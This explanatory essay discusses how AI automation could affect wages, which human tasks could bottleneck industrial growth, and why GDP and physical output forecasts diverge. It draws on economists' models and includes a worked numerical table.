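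The shift is easier when it happens within a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time with clients and needs little retraining. Jones makes a similar point about radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Taxi drivers are in a worse position because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

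### Would wages stay flat?

Schlogl and Sumner's forecast of crowded service work and stagnant wages resembles the period before the turning point. Wages could even fall at first, because workers would have to compete with robots for buildings and tools, which the example leaves out.

The forecast is less convincing as a description of a permanent state, because if production always needs some human work, a growing stock of machines eventually makes that work scarce and expensive. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers, but only if machines vastly outperform people. In the example, wages do not rise when M grows tenfold, but they rise seventeenfold when it grows a hundredfold.

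Wages could stay flat for much longer if machines kept taking over human tasks. If the human share of tasks halved each time M doubled, the economy would never reach the turning point. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data both improve existing machines and help automate new tasks. When the economy also accumulates capital, growth becomes explosive but wages stagnate in the long run. People always keep some tasks, though their share shrinks towards zero. Schlogl and Sumner's robot economy without a turning point is therefore possible, but only if automation keeps freeing workers as fast as the remaining tasks need them.

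Displaced workers may also end up in jobs that production does not need. In the example, factories need every hour of human work, so demand for it rises with output. If displaced workers instead crowd into personal services that customers can easily do without, these workers' pay could fall even as a few skilled trades become very well paid.

### Which human tasks could hold up a factory?

Binder accepts that people may continue to do services such as babysitting and singing, and that these may become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it ever did, but the barber's pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen. Binder argues that a shortage of babysitters does not stop a robot from building another robot. The tasks left to people would slow industrial growth only if they were in mines, power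 stations, building sites or factories.

This rules out many of the usual examples of tasks left to humans. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks likely to stay human includes running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport, but neither is needed to make steel. Rewiring a building is different, because someone has to wire new factories too.

However, the separation is complete only if industry needs no people. If it still needs some electricians, it has to compete for workers with everyone who wants a human nurse or teacher. As people get richer, they may want more nurses and teachers. Human services could then slow industrial growth after the turning point by drawing away workers that industry needs.

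### GDP and physical output

Another difference is that Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP per person, while Binder estimates how much steel, machinery and electricity an automated economy could produce and deliberately does not convert this into GDP.

The two can diverge because real GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose physical goods receive 20 per cent of spending at first and human services receive the rest, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Goods output doubles every year, while services do not grow at all:

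| Year | Physical output | Goods' share of spending | GDP | GDP growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.9% | 1.18 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.0% | 1.21 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5% | 1.23 | 1.5% |

After four years the economy produces sixteen times as many goods, but GDP is only 23 per cent higher, because goods have become so cheap that another doubling adds little to the total. Something similar has happened with computers. According to Conversable Economist, Jones estimates that a desk computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

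The better measure depends on the question. Binder prefers physical output because military power depends on how many weapons a country can build, whatever they cost. For living standards, even GDP may be a poor guide. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate welfare from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. They find that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations show it roughly doubling. But with an interest rate 4 percentage points higher, the same method shows well-being falling by more than half.

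The divergence in the table also depends on how people use the goods. GDP includes investment, and Binder's economy reinvests much of what it makes. If half of all spending always went to new machines and factories, and production of these doubled every year, GDP would grow by about 41 per cent a year even if nothing else grew. GDP is therefore likely to grow slowly during an industrial boom only if most spending goes to services performed by people or other things that robots cannot make more of.

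The choice of measure does not explain most of the gap between the two forecasts either. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, machines get about 4 per cent better at their tasks each year and the capital stock grows by about 3 per cent. The work machines do would then double roughly every ten years, whereas Binder expects a fully automated economy to double its output every year or two.
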